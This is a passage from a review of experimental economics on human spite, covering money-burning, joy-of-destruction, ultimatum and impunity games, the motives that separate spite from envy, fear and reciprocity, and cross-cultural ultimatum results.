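# Spite in human experiments: money burning, rejected offers and the punishment of cooperators

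## What spite is and how an experiment can isolate it

Spite is the willingness to accept a loss to make another person worse off, without expecting any material gain. Economists study it with small games played for money, in which one person can give up part of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. This research is newer than the work on generosity and fairness, but *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) collected 95 studies from 38 countries, with 24,086 participants, in which people could reduce another player's income with no prospect of financial gain.

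When a participant in such a game pays 1 euro and a stranger loses 5, her reason is much harder to establish than her action. She may have envied the stranger, feared that he was about to do the same to her, or misread the instructions, and the data are the same in each case. Much of the work in designing these experiments goes into setting up the game so that fewer of these reasons could apply.

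### A negative weight on another person's money

Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, define a spiteful person as one who always puts a negative value on the payoffs of the people who matter for comparison, however the money is distributed and however fairly those people have behaved. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, turned the idea into a formula. In its simplest form, for two players, it reads:

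utility = own money + w × the other person's money

The weight w is how much the chooser values one unit of the other person's money, relative to one unit of their own. It is zero for a selfish person, positive for an altruist and negative for a spiteful person. Levine assumes that w lies between −1 and 1, so nobody cares more about an opponent's money than about their own.

Suppose two players hold 10 each, and one of them can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money. Her utility is her own money plus w times the other player's. If she does nothing, her utility is 10 + 10w. If she burns the money, it is 9 + 5w, which is greater only if w is below −0.2. If paying 1 destroyed only 3, she would give up 1 and gain −3w, so she would do it only if w were below −1/3. In general, she will pay c to destroy d only if w is below −c/d.

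The price of harm therefore determines how spiteful someone must be to burn money. A person with a w of −0.25 burns money in the first game but not in the second. If 20% of participants destroy money in one experiment and 10% in another, the second group may be just as spiteful but have faced a higher price. Each decision also gives only a bound on w. If someone who burns money in the first game does so out of spite, their w is below −0.2, but the experimenter can't tell how far below.

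When destruction is free, the threshold is zero, so anyone who puts even a slight negative weight on the other person's payoff will burn. But a perfectly selfish person is indifferent between burning and not burning and may burn on a whim, so burning is not clear evidence of spite. Destruction was free in several well-known experiments. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) object that harm without a cost to the actor does not meet the standard definition of spite.

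With a constant w and a constant price, someone who wants to destroy any money should want to destroy as much as the rules allow. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) offers some support for this. When people had repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost, most either avoided spite altogether or did the maximum damage. But a fixed weight cannot fully explain how people treat each other, because the same people often pay to help others in one situation and pay to harm them in another (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002, *Why Social Preferences Matter*). Fehr and Schmidt's word "always" is thus a very strong requirement, and no single choice in a laboratory could show that someone meets it. An experiment can show that someone acted on a negative w in a setting where the other usual reasons for harm were missing.

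### The biologist's definition

Biologists use the word more strictly. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) follows the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1970 work in defining a behavior as spiteful if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient, where fitness is the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors a social trait when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B the effect on the recipient and R their genetic relatedness. Harm makes B negative, so a spiteful trait can spread only if R is negative too. That happens when the bystanders who gain from the victim's removal as a competitor are genetically more similar to the actor than the victim is.

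If C = 1 and B = −5, the rule requires R < −0.2, the same threshold as in the money example. The algebra is identical, but R describes genetic relatedness, while w describes what a person wants.

Most harm in nature is not spite in the biologist's sense, because the animal that causes it benefits. Patel and colleagues reanalyzed "super-territories", in which an animal holds more ground than it needs and so keeps others out. In their model the holder's own offspring face less competition as a result, which makes the behavior selfish, though some earlier researchers had explained it as spite. An hour-long experiment cannot measure lifetime fitness, so a money game cannot demonstrate spite in Hamilton's sense. Human experiments instead study what Watson and colleagues call functional or psychological spite, in which the harm is an end in itself and any later benefit is secondary.

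### Other reasons to pay for someone's loss

Envy is the most obvious alternative explanation to spite. If a chooser with 10 pays 1 to destroy 5 of another player's 20, they end with 9 and 15, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 6. Someone who dislikes being behind may find that worth the money without wishing to hurt an equal. Economists call the dislike of unequal outcomes inequity aversion, and model it with separate terms for being ahead and being behind. Fehr and Schmidt group "envy or spitefulness" together, but a spiteful person, unlike an envious one, would keep destroying the other player's money once the gap is gone.

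A wish for rank is harder to separate from spite. In the first example, the burner gives up 1 to move from a tie at 10 each to a lead of 9 to 5. Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue in *Punishment*, a review of the evidence, that people who pay to harm others often want to equalize their payoffs with the target's or get ahead, more than they want to avenge an injury or deter the next one. Whether to count this as spite is partly a matter of definition, since a person who wants to be ahead does want the other to have less. The two motives would lead to different choices if harming the other could not change who was ahead.

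Revenge is a response to something the other person has already done. Economists treat it as a form of reciprocity, which means responding to kindness with kindness and to hostility with hostility, even when neither brings a material gain. Fehr and Fischbacher judged revenge to be the dominant motive when people reduce others' payoffs, and thought spiteful choices were quantitatively less important.

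Someone may also destroy another player's money because she fears that the other player will destroy hers, which researchers call pre-emptive retaliation. In the game with 10 each, suppose she is sure that the other player will burn 5 of her money. She loses that 5 whatever she does, and her own burning still costs her 1 and removes 5 from the other player, so her threshold stays at −0.2. Expecting harm therefore gives her no material reason to inflict it. It can lead her to burn only by making her angrier, which in the formula means a lower w toward this opponent. Fear does give a selfish person a good reason to attack when striking first stops the other player from striking. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, describe a game of this kind by Abbink and de Haan, in which a player can pay to "deactivate" a partner, who then cannot strike back.

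People also harm others as a means of enforcing a rule. The target's behavior does not always reveal the punisher's motive. Karakostas and colleagues give the example of a group member who punishes someone who contributed an average amount. The punisher may be acting out of nastiness, or may think that the average contributor can be reformed but the worst free riders cannot.

The last group of motives has little to do with the other person. A participant given only one button may press it out of boredom or curiosity, or because they think the experimenter expects it (a demand effect). In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to prevent this by placing the destruction decision within a much longer task, rating magazine advertisements. Watson and colleagues instead let people give up 1 point to either raise or lower the other player's score by 3. Only 29 of their 346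 participants chose to lower it. When the researchers later asked participants what they had done, 16 of these 29 answered, and only 9 of the 16 correctly said that they had lowered the other player's score. The other 7 may have been ashamed, or they may have moved the slider the wrong way. Because so few people choose harm, a few mistakes can account for a large share of the apparent spite.

### Four games

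In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. According to Fehr and Schmidt, dictators give away between 10 and 25 percent on average, and the most common choices are nothing and half. The standard version can hardly detect spite, because selfish and spiteful dictators both give zero, the least the rules allow. Some later versions let the dictator reduce the other player's earnings directly.

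The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer therefore pays to harm the proposer, at a price set by the offer. Turning down 2 out of 10 costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8, which requires a w below −0.25. Turning down an even split requires a w below −1, outside the range that Levine allows. Responders reject offers of less than 20 percent about half the time. If spite were the reason, about half the population would have to be markedly spiteful, which is hard to reconcile with how many people give money away in the dictator game. Researchers usually attribute these rejections to the unfairness of the offer.

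In a public goods game, the interests of the individual and the group conflict. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor gets back only 0.4 for each token given, so each player earns most by keeping everything. Yet if all four contribute everything, they end with 32 each, against 20 if nobody contributes. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings, often spending 1 token to remove 3. Punishing free riders looks like enforcing a rule. That explanation is weaker when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher, and researchers call this antisocial punishment.

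Destruction games have no bargaining or common pool, only the option to destroy other players' money. In the money-burning game, which Zizzo and Oswald introduced in 2001, participants first earn money, some of them receive an arbitrary bonus, and everyone can then pay to burn other people's earnings. Abbink and Sadrieh's joy-of-destruction game removes the inequality, at least in expectation. Two players earn endowments and then simultaneously decide how much of each other's money to destroy. In the original version, destruction was free and the same pairs met for up to ten rounds. One group could see exactly what the partner had done. In the other, a random draw also destroyed some money and the victim saw only the total loss, so the victim usually couldn't tell whether the partner had destroyed any. Later researchers have mostly played the game once, and many have charged for destruction.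 Abbink and Herrmann's version uses the same price as the worked example, 1 for 5 destroyed.

### Procedure

Playing only once (one-shot play) matters because harming someone can bring later gains when the same people meet again. A responder who rejects a low offer today may get a better one tomorrow. Some economists suspect that participants bring habits from repeated dealings in ordinary life into the laboratory, where those habits make no sense. Fehr and Fischbacher tested this with ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent. Proposers could see their responder's past behavior in one condition but not in the other, so responders could gain from a reputation for toughness only in the first. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that the vast majority of players understand the difference between the two conditions.

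Anonymity keeps players from retaliating against each other after the experiment. Jeon and Mago say it also prevents social comparison and status seeking, but this goes too far. A player can know that she has 9 and the other player has 5 without knowing who the other player is, and Abbink and Sadrieh concede that a wish for higher relative standing could explain some of their results. Experimenters pay players real money so that spiteful choices cost them something, which they would not in a hypothetical game.

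In the strategy method, participants decide in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise, and the experimenter pays them according to the one that does. An ultimatum responder, for example, states for each possible offer from 0 to 10 whether she would accept it. This helps in studying spite because the revealing situations, such as an offer of 1 or 9, may rarely come up otherwise. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes the economist Reinhard Selten's original procedure, in which participants first played the game in the ordinary way and wrote down a full strategy only once they understood it. Most current experiments skip this practice stage, and there is some dispute about whether the method distorts the answers.

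Experimenters can separate spite from rival explanations mainly through four design features. One of these, hiding people's actions, also frees them from the shame or fear of reprisal that might have held them back.

| Design feature | Rival motive it removes | What can still be at work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal endowments | Envy of someone richer | Wish to come out ahead |
| One-sided power to destroy | Fear of being harmed first | Boredom, curiosity, error |
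| Hidden action | Teaching the victim a lesson | Private satisfaction in punishing |
| Single play | Revenge for earlier rounds, deterrence in later ones | Anger at harm expected in the same round |

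## Paying to destroy another person's money

### Burning in unequal groups

In July 1998, 116 people, most of them students, gambled in groups of four at Warwick University for an experiment reported in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001). They sat behind screens and played with an experimental currency, the doblon, worth 0.6 pence. In each of ten rounds, a player received 100 doblons and could bet any part of them. One bet in three won the player twice the stake and the others lost it, so betting made no profit on average but soon left some players richer than others. Zizzo and Oswald added to this inequality by giving the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet 130 doblons a round instead of 100, and then a gift of 500. All four players knew about this, and knew that the alphabet was the only reason.

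The favored players now held about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could pay to "eliminate" any part of anyone's money. Destroying one doblon cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session. After practicing on the screen, all four players made a single decision at the same time. Nobody could gain money by burning. Zizzo and Oswald had assumed that the highest price would almost stop the burning, but 62.5% of players burned, and the average player had 48.7% of her earnings destroyed by the others. Confusion explains little of this, because 58% burned even among players who had heard a spoken explanation of the rules and whose later answers showed that they understood them.

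The price had little effect on how much players destroyed until it reached its highest level, 0.25. Averaged over all players, the amount destroyed was about 940 doblons at the three lower prices and 525 at the highest. Zizzo and Oswald give a range of −0.07 to −0.9 for the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the amount destroyed when the price rises by 1%. However, their detailed results show an elasticity near zero up to a price of 0.1 and of −1.15 at 0.25. The share of players who burned anything did not vary with the price.

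This is hard to reconcile with a fixed weight on other people's money. At a price of 0.02, anyone with a w below −0.02 should burn, but at a price of 0.25, only people with a w below −0.25 should. The share of burners could stay the same only if almost nobody's w lay between those two values. The result may be peculiar to this experiment, though, since Karakostas and colleagues pooled many studies and found that price does affect how often people destroy money.

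One rule may have weakened the effect of the price. The researchers raised any negative final balance to zero, so a player who expected the others to burn all her money could burn theirs for free. About a quarter of the players did lose everything, but burners were no more likely to than non-burners. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because players may have expected a different outcome when they chose.

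The richer a player was, the more of their money the others burned. Some of this would happen even if players burned at random, since a rich player has more to lose, so Zizzo and Oswald simulated random burning for comparison. The correlation between a victim's rank in wealth and rank in money lost to burning was 0.16 in the simulations and 0.58 in the experiment.

Players who had received no gifts responded to the source of others' money as well as the amount. Each favored player had received 800 doblons more than the others, and the unfavored players burned roughly one extra doblon for each doblon of that advantage. They burned much less of the money that others had won by betting. The price of burning may have mattered so little partly because someone who wants to cancel a gift has a set amount to destroy, whatever it costs. But nearly all the rich players were also favored, so the experiment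 cannot cleanly separate resentment of wealth from resentment of luck.

Favored players, by contrast, targeted betting money about twice as heavily as gift money, and 15% of the burners among them burned the poorer players at least as much as the other favored player. Zizzo and Oswald think that these players expected others to burn their money and wanted to do the same in return. One wrote that he had known the others would "fry" him, and added, "So I fried them first (1000 each!)".

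Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, tested how much of the burning depended on this expectation. Seventy-two people in Oxford played the same game, except that only the decision of one player in each group, drawn at random afterwards, took effect. If a player's own decision counted, nobody else could touch her money, so she had no reason to think that she would lose it all anyway. About 48% still burned, and favored players did so as often as the others. Removing the fear of loss may not explain the fall from 62.5%, because Zizzo had also changed the mix of prices and improved the instructions. At the price of 0.25, where the designs could be compared directly, neither the share of burners nor the amount they burned differed significantly. A player could also still resent the others for what she thought they were trying to do to her, even though their decisions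 could not take effect if hers did.

### Unfair procedures

Another of Zizzo's experiments is a good test of whether burners were spiteful in the strict sense. Players who paid a flat fee of 10% of their own score could then destroy as much as they liked at no extra charge. Anyone with a constant negative w who paid the fee should have destroyed everything they could, but only 2 of 32 active players did.

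In about half of the sessions, players could also steal. Theft hurts the victim just as much as burning does and makes the thief richer, so a spiteful player and a greedy one should both have stolen everything. Instead, the average player left between £5 and £13 unstolen, depending on the condition, and a third of players both stole and burned money. Zizzo takes this as a sign that players had a particular distribution in mind. Players also interfered less with other people's money when the extra payments had gone to the most successful gamblers instead of to players chosen alphabetically.

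Researchers distinguish between an unfair outcome, such as a large gap in pay, and an unfair procedure for arriving at it. Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural unfair wage differentials effects on unethical behavior*, examined the effect of procedure in a setting closer to a workplace. Their participants completed tasks, and under a discriminatory rule some received nothing however well they had worked. These non-earners then played a joy-of-destruction game with coworkers who had earned money and had no part in making the rule. According to Jeon and Mago, they destroyed significantly more than non-earners did when pay depended on performance or when the experimenters assigned it arbitrarily. Under those other rules, a dislike of inequality helped predict who would destroy more. Under the discriminatory rule, almost all non-earners destroyed a lot.

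Unfair conduct by the players themselves has a similar effect. In a 2018 experiment by Dietmar Fehr, participants could cheat on a paid task, and there was more money burning when inequality came from dishonesty. Niszczota and Grützner found that people would pay to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a large language model for a task.

The evidence is mixed on whether people leave an honestly earned advantage alone. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, matched 184 people with a richer partner and let only the poorer player burn money. In one condition, a computer drew the endowments at random. In the other, they depended on how many times each player could click a mouse in a minute. The share of burners was 32% in the random condition and 39% in the effort condition, which is not a significant difference. But burners in the effort condition destroyed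 much more, an average of 6.4 of the 10 available units compared with 3.3 in the random condition.

Celse suggests that people feel envy and resentment more strongly when they have worked in vain. But participants may also have found the effort condition unfair. Random roles limited one partner to €16, while the other could earn up to €32, so clicking harder could not have closed the largest gaps, and participants who realized this had reason to find that condition unfair too. Some evidence from outside the laboratory still suggests that earning money does not protect it from being burned. Zeballos found that 55% of the Bolivian dairy farmers in his sample burned money, and that the more productive farmers were more likely to be the victims.

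### Destroying an equal's money

Some players were ahead of others in all of these games, but nobody could expect to be ahead in Abbink and Sadrieh's joy-of-destruction game. Forty students played it at Tilburg University. Their earnings varied at random, and in each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money. They destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see what they had done, and in 39.4% when a random loss of up to €1.60 could hide it.

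Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty and that fear of reprisal usually restrains them. Some of their results support this. When destruction was visible, it soon declined, then rose sharply in the final round, when the victim could no longer retaliate. Students with low endowments did not destroy more than the rest, as they would have if envy had motivated them. In the hidden game, students who had just suffered a large loss did not retaliate more than others.

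But a player who can destroy money unseen knows that her partner can do the same. If people harm those from whom they expect harm, hiding will increase destruction even when few of them enjoy it, and Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that pre-emptive retaliation could explain their results. In the hidden game, students destroyed 20.4% of the maximum overall, and about half of what they could when they destroyed anything, although destroying the rest would have cost them nothing. Some of this restraint may have been tactical, since a very large loss would have given them away. The experiment also had only 40 students, in 20 pairs, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about people in general.

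In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Herrmann reduced the game to a single round and charged players for destroying another person's money. In the open version 10% of players paid to do so, compared with 25.8% in the hidden version, where the money might also disappear by chance. Neither version had a later round in which players could retaliate, so fear of retaliation can't explain the difference. Their explanation is that harming someone feels less wrong when bad luck might have done the same.

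The players' expectations also suggest that they acted out of fear. Jeon and Mago report that, among players who destroyed money, 56.3% in the hidden version and 85.7% in the open one expected the other player to destroy theirs. But this does not prove that the expectation caused the act, because a spiteful person may assume that other people are spiteful too.

### A formula for the motives

Jeon and Mago propose a utility function that keeps the possible motives apart. Suppose a player can pay c to destroy an amount D of the other player's money. Her utility has five parts:

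- her own final money;
- s, the value she places on how the two final payoffs compare;
- a, her satisfaction from the act of destroying, whatever the damage;
- h × D, her satisfaction from the damage, which grows with its size;
- r, her wish to answer hostility that she has suffered or expects.

The last three count only if she destroys. She will therefore do so when

a + h × D + r + (the change in s) > c

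If h is the only motive, she destroys when h > c/D, which is the condition w < −c/D with h in place of −w. If a is the only motive, she destroys whenever the act itself is worth c to her, regardless of the amount of damage.

Spite in the ordinary sense is closer to h than to a. A player who presses the button to see what happens has a positive a but may not wish anyone ill. An experimenter could tell a and h apart by holding the cost constant and varying the damage, since only players with a positive h would respond.

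Equal endowments affect only s, so a, h and r remain. Jeon and Mago argue that a dominated in Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden game, because destruction was free and the destroyer had an alibi. That does not follow, because r may also have been large, since players had good reason to suspect their partners. To remove r from the sum, researchers have to make the partner powerless or ask what a player would do to a partner known to be peaceful.

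### Pleasure or fear

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, did both with 300 students. Burning was free in every part, so even a weak motive could lead a student to burn. In most sessions, the students first played the ordinary simultaneous game. They also estimated the chance that their partner would burn, and stated whether they would burn the money of a partner who had burned and of one who had not. In a separate part, each student held 30 Czech crowns and could burn 30 of the 60 crowns held by a partner who had no decision to make.

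A spiteful person, or one who always wants to be ahead, would burn money in all of these situations. Someone who dislikes inequality would burn the money of a partner who burns and of the richer, inactive partner. A reciprocal person would burn only the money of a partner who burns. By these criteria, 1.7% of the students were spiteful, 6% were averse to inequality and 45% were reciprocal. Another 45% never burned. Only 2% gave inconsistent answers, which suggests that few students burned on a whim.

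In the ordinary game, 8.6% burned money, or about 26 people. Fifteen of them were reciprocal and five were spiteful. Among students who were reciprocal or disliked inequality, those who estimated the danger to be higher were more likely to burn. Staněk and colleagues also repeated the comparison between open and hidden destruction and found no significant difference, although they had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's.

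This is the most direct evidence that retaliation, rather than pleasure, lies behind most burning. The test for spite is strict, because a player who shows restraint even once fails it, but a person with a constant negative w would have passed easily when burning was free. In another experiment that Staněk and colleagues describe, Jauernig and Uhl let players commit in advance to not burning. Others harmed these players less often than those who had kept the option to burn, as we would expect if the harm was a response to a threat.

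Fear has a much larger effect when destroying the other player is also a defense. Abbink and de Haan (2014) devised a first-strike game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. A player can pay to "deactivate" a partner, who then loses everything earned in earlier rounds and earns much less in later ones. Jeon and Mago report that nobody used this power when only one player had it, but the destruction rate was 77.8% when both did. Most strikes came in the first round, and pairs who got through it peacefully rarely attacked later.

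Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi found the same pattern in a one-round version. About half of their participants attacked when both sides could, compared with 4% when only one side could. When participants could buy protection instead of attacking, most of the previous attackers bought it.

In a two-sided first-strike game, striking protects a player from being struck. If striking costs 1 and being struck costs 5, a selfish player should strike once the chance of an attack is above one in five. The high strike rates in these games therefore reflect self-defense and are little evidence of spite, or of how people behave in joy-of-destruction games, where striking protects no one.

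The rates in one-sided games are more relevant to spite, but they vary. The rates in first-strike games were 0% and 4%, while Jeon and Mago cite 15.5% in a game by Kessler and colleagues and 11% in an experiment they ran with Chowdhury. Jeon and Mago conclude that some people destroy other people's money out of pure malice.

Several differences between the games may account for the gap. Destruction was free in the experiment with Chowdhury, so people who did not care either way could destroy on a whim, whereas Abbink and de Haan's players had to pay. Their players also did more harm, since a strike ruined the other player for the rest of the game. That should appeal to a person with a constant negative w, who gets more damage for the money, but it may repel someone who would enjoy a small act of nastiness. Participants may also see the options differently. A strike is plainly a means of protection,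 so a player who faces no threat can see that she has no use for it. In a destruction game, destroying money is often the only thing to do.

Chance could explain the difference between 0% and 4%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole range. A sample of 30 would contain no strikers about 29% of the time if 4% of people would strike an unarmed opponent, but only about 3% of the time if 11% would.

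### Under the cover of a group

*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best estimates of how many people will pay to harm a peaceful stranger, based on five experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the most detailed experiment, 795 Slovak university students each held €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of another player's money. If damage is the motive, paying is worthwhile only for someone with a w below −0.1. The students decided separately what to do if the other player destroyed their money and if the other player did not. A decision to destroy a peaceful player's money cannot be explained by retaliation or by envy of someone richer, though it could reflect a wish to get ahead.

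When students decided individually, 4% destroyed a peaceful player's money. In another condition, the researchers matched each student with two strangers from a different session. All three decided privately, and a random draw determined whose choice would apply to the whole group, without anyone in the group learning whose it was. In this condition, 13% chose to destroy.

This effect depended on members being able to hide their choices. When group members sat together and could see one another's choices, 7% chose to destroy. When groups of three talked for up to four minutes and made a joint decision, the rate was 2%. Of the few groups whose middle member had initially favored destruction, 89% decided against it. Jeon and Mago's statement that group decision-making can amplify destruction is therefore true only of groups in which members can't see who did what.

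Bauer and colleagues argue that people inclined to harm others usually hold back to preserve a good opinion of themselves, and that shared responsibility makes it easier to do harm and keep that good opinion. They tested several other explanations. Students were not trying to please their groupmates, since 46% expected both of them to be peaceful and only 7% expected both to destroy. Being in a group also did not make people more inclined to press buttons. In a later survey, adults rated the questionnaire with an emoticon whose color they could change, and those who shared responsibility with a group changed it no more often than the rest.

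A more serious complication is that harm was cheaper in the group condition of the student experiment. The target was also a group of three, so the same 50 cents of a student's own money did three times as much damage. A student who only slightly disliked others' gains might therefore destroy money in the group condition but not alone. However, the number of victims made little difference in a pilot experiment with adolescents, and acting under cover of a group again had an effect in an experiment with a single victim.

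The pattern also held among adults. In a Slovak sample of 4,243, group cover raised the destruction of a peaceful player's money from 13% to 21%, although participants were not assigned to conditions fully at random because of a misunderstanding with the survey company. In another sample, participants could pay 20 cents either to take €1 from a passive stranger or to give the stranger €1. Group cover raised the share who chose harm from 3.3% to 5.2%. The relative increase was about the same as in the larger sample, but far fewer people were destructive, perhaps because the option to help made the task seem less like a conflict. Of those who decided alone, 14.7% paid to help the stranger, more than four times the share who paid to do harm.

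## Turning down unfair and over-generous offers

Few people in destruction games pay to harm a stranger who has left them alone, but far more will pay to harm one who has offered them too little. Since Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced the ultimatum game in 1982, experimenters have run it with students in many countries and found much the same result. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that student proposers offer 40 to 45% of the money on average, that the most common offer is half, and that responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. Raising the stake to as much as three months' income changes little.

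These rejections fit a negative w surprisingly well. A responder who rejects a share x of the money gives up x and takes 1 − x away from the proposer, so she will reject if

w < −x / (1 − x)

The threshold is −0.11 for an offer of 10%, −0.25 for 20% and −0.43 for 30%. Someone with a w of −0.3 would reject 10% and 20% and accept 30% or more. Someone who wishes nobody ill but thinks that a decent proposer offers at least a quarter of the money would make the same choices. Experimenters tell these two people apart by changing who is responsible for the offer, or who loses when the responder rejects it.

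### Offers that nobody chose

People often reject offers below 40% from another person but do so much less when they believe they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* (2024). This difference shows that they don't simply dislike small sums. But it does little to separate spite from punishment, because a computer has no money to lose and so there is no one to spite or punish.

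A better test keeps a human recipient but takes away that person's choice of offer. In 1995, Sally Blount told some responders that a random device would split $10 between them and another participant. The lowest amount they would accept averaged $1.20, compared with $2.91 when the other participant chose the split. A responder with the first minimum behaves as if her w were about −0.14, and one with the second as if it were about −0.41. Rejecting a given split takes the same amount from the other participant in both cases, so a fixed dislike of other people's gains can't explain the difference.

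In *On the Nature of Fair Intentions* (2003), Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had proposers choose between two splits of 10. One split always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, while the other varied across four games. Each responder stated what she would do in all four.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected the 8–2 split |
|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
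| None (8–2 again) | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 9% |

Harming the proposer costs the same in every row, so anyone with a constant w below −0.25 should have rejected the 8–2 split all four times. At most 9% of the 45 responders, or four people, can have done so, and a strong dislike of being behind could explain their choices equally well. The other rejections depended on what the proposer could have offered instead. Responders rejected the 8–2 split least often when it was the more generous of the two options.

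### When rejection costs only the responder

In an impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. A spiteful responder offered 2 out of 10 has no reason to reject, since she would lose the 2 without reducing the proposer's 8. A responder who dislikes inequality has no reason to reject either, because doing so would widen the gap between them from 6 to 8.

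*Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* reports more rejections of unfair offers in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, where a rejection does not reduce the proposer's payoff. We would expect this if harming the proposer matters to responders. But in experiments published by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues in 2009, 30 to 40% of responders still rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70% in the ultimatum game. The impunity rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so these responders were not trying to send a message either. They seem to have given up the money because they found the terms unacceptable.

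Researchers disagree about how much of the ordinary rejection rate this reaction can explain. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* used modified anonymous games and concluded that emotion can be enough to make people reject, even if they don't care what the rejection achieves. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) concluded that social preferences matter more. Its participants rejected far less often under impunity, although they reported more anger. Both results are possible if anger makes people want to reject and the consequences influence whether they do.

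In the impunity game, rejecting an offer doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff, so only the rejections that disappear in that game could have been meant to make the proposer lose money. In Yamagishi's experiments, roughly half of rejections disappeared. These came from people who wanted to punish unfairness or close the gap in payoffs, as well as any who were spiteful.

### Whether people who reject unfair offers are fair themselves

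Some theorists see rejection as one side of a general disposition called strong reciprocity. Strong reciprocators reward cooperation and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off and they will never meet the other person again. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, contrasts this with weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate for long-term benefits and deter free riders in ways that require little sacrifice. If rejection comes from strong reciprocity, the people who reject low offers should also be the ones who share money and return favors.

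In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) had the same participants play several games. Those who rejected unfair offers were no more generous in the dictator game, and no more likely to repay trust or to cooperate, than those who accepted them. The rejecters' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they turned down low offers to avoid accepting an inferior position. The researchers concluded that rejecting an unfair offer is not evidence of a general preference for fairness.

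But an average can hide two opposite groups. Suppose half of all rejecters give away 50% as dictators and the other half give nothing, while everyone who accepts low offers gives 25%. Rejecters and accepters then both give 25% on average, so rejection and giving appear unrelated. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found this kind of mixture in two large experiments, reported in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*. Some of the people who rejected low offers divided money fairly as dictators. Others behaved selfishly, and the researchers call this second group spiteful.

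This is a good answer to the claim that rejection has nothing to do with fairness, but calling the rejecters "spiteful" goes beyond the evidence. A person who keeps everything as a dictator and rejects a low offer as a responder holds others to a standard she doesn't meet herself. She may be touchy about her status, or vengeful, without wishing to harm anyone who treats her well. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) cites work of this kind to support the view that spiteful punishment is as important as altruistic punishment. Researchers would need to show that selfish rejecters also harm people who have been fair to them, and the destruction games suggest that few would.

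Unusually generous people are no keener than others to punish. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that people who had donated a kidney to a stranger rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. Participants who described themselves as altruistic on a questionnaire did reject more of these offers, but the kidney donors scored no higher on that questionnaire than the comparison group.

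### Fifteen societies

Early comparisons between countries used students, who behaved similarly everywhere. In 1996, results from the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, were a surprise. Their proposers offered only 26% on average, and their responders rejected just one of 21 offers, although more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30%.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports on ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. The Tsimane of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers, although nearly half were 30% or less. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less.

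Henrich and colleagues think that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled and behaved accordingly. Many Hadza hunters share meat only because they fear gossip and ostracism, and in the game they made low offers and often rejected them. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working with people outside the family. These two factors explained 68% of the variation in average offers.

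The design was less informative about rejections, because responders reacted only to the offers they received. The Au of Papua New Guinea, for example, received just one offer of 20% or less. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) therefore used the strategy method in a second round of fieldwork, reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*. They recruited 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including nomadic foragers, herders, workers in the city of Accra and American students. Proposers could offer any multiple of 10% of the stake, which was generally one day's local wage, and responders said in advance whether they would accept each possible offer. The experimenters taught players one at a time with coins and notes, and let them play only after they had worked out the payments correctly in two test cases in a row.

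In every population, rejections became rarer as offers rose from zero to half of the money. Henrich and colleagues report that 56.5% of all responders rejected an offer of 10%. The rate was under 15% among the Tsimane, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Samburu of Kenya, and the villagers of Isanga in Tanzania and Yasawa in Fiji, and over 60% in four other populations.

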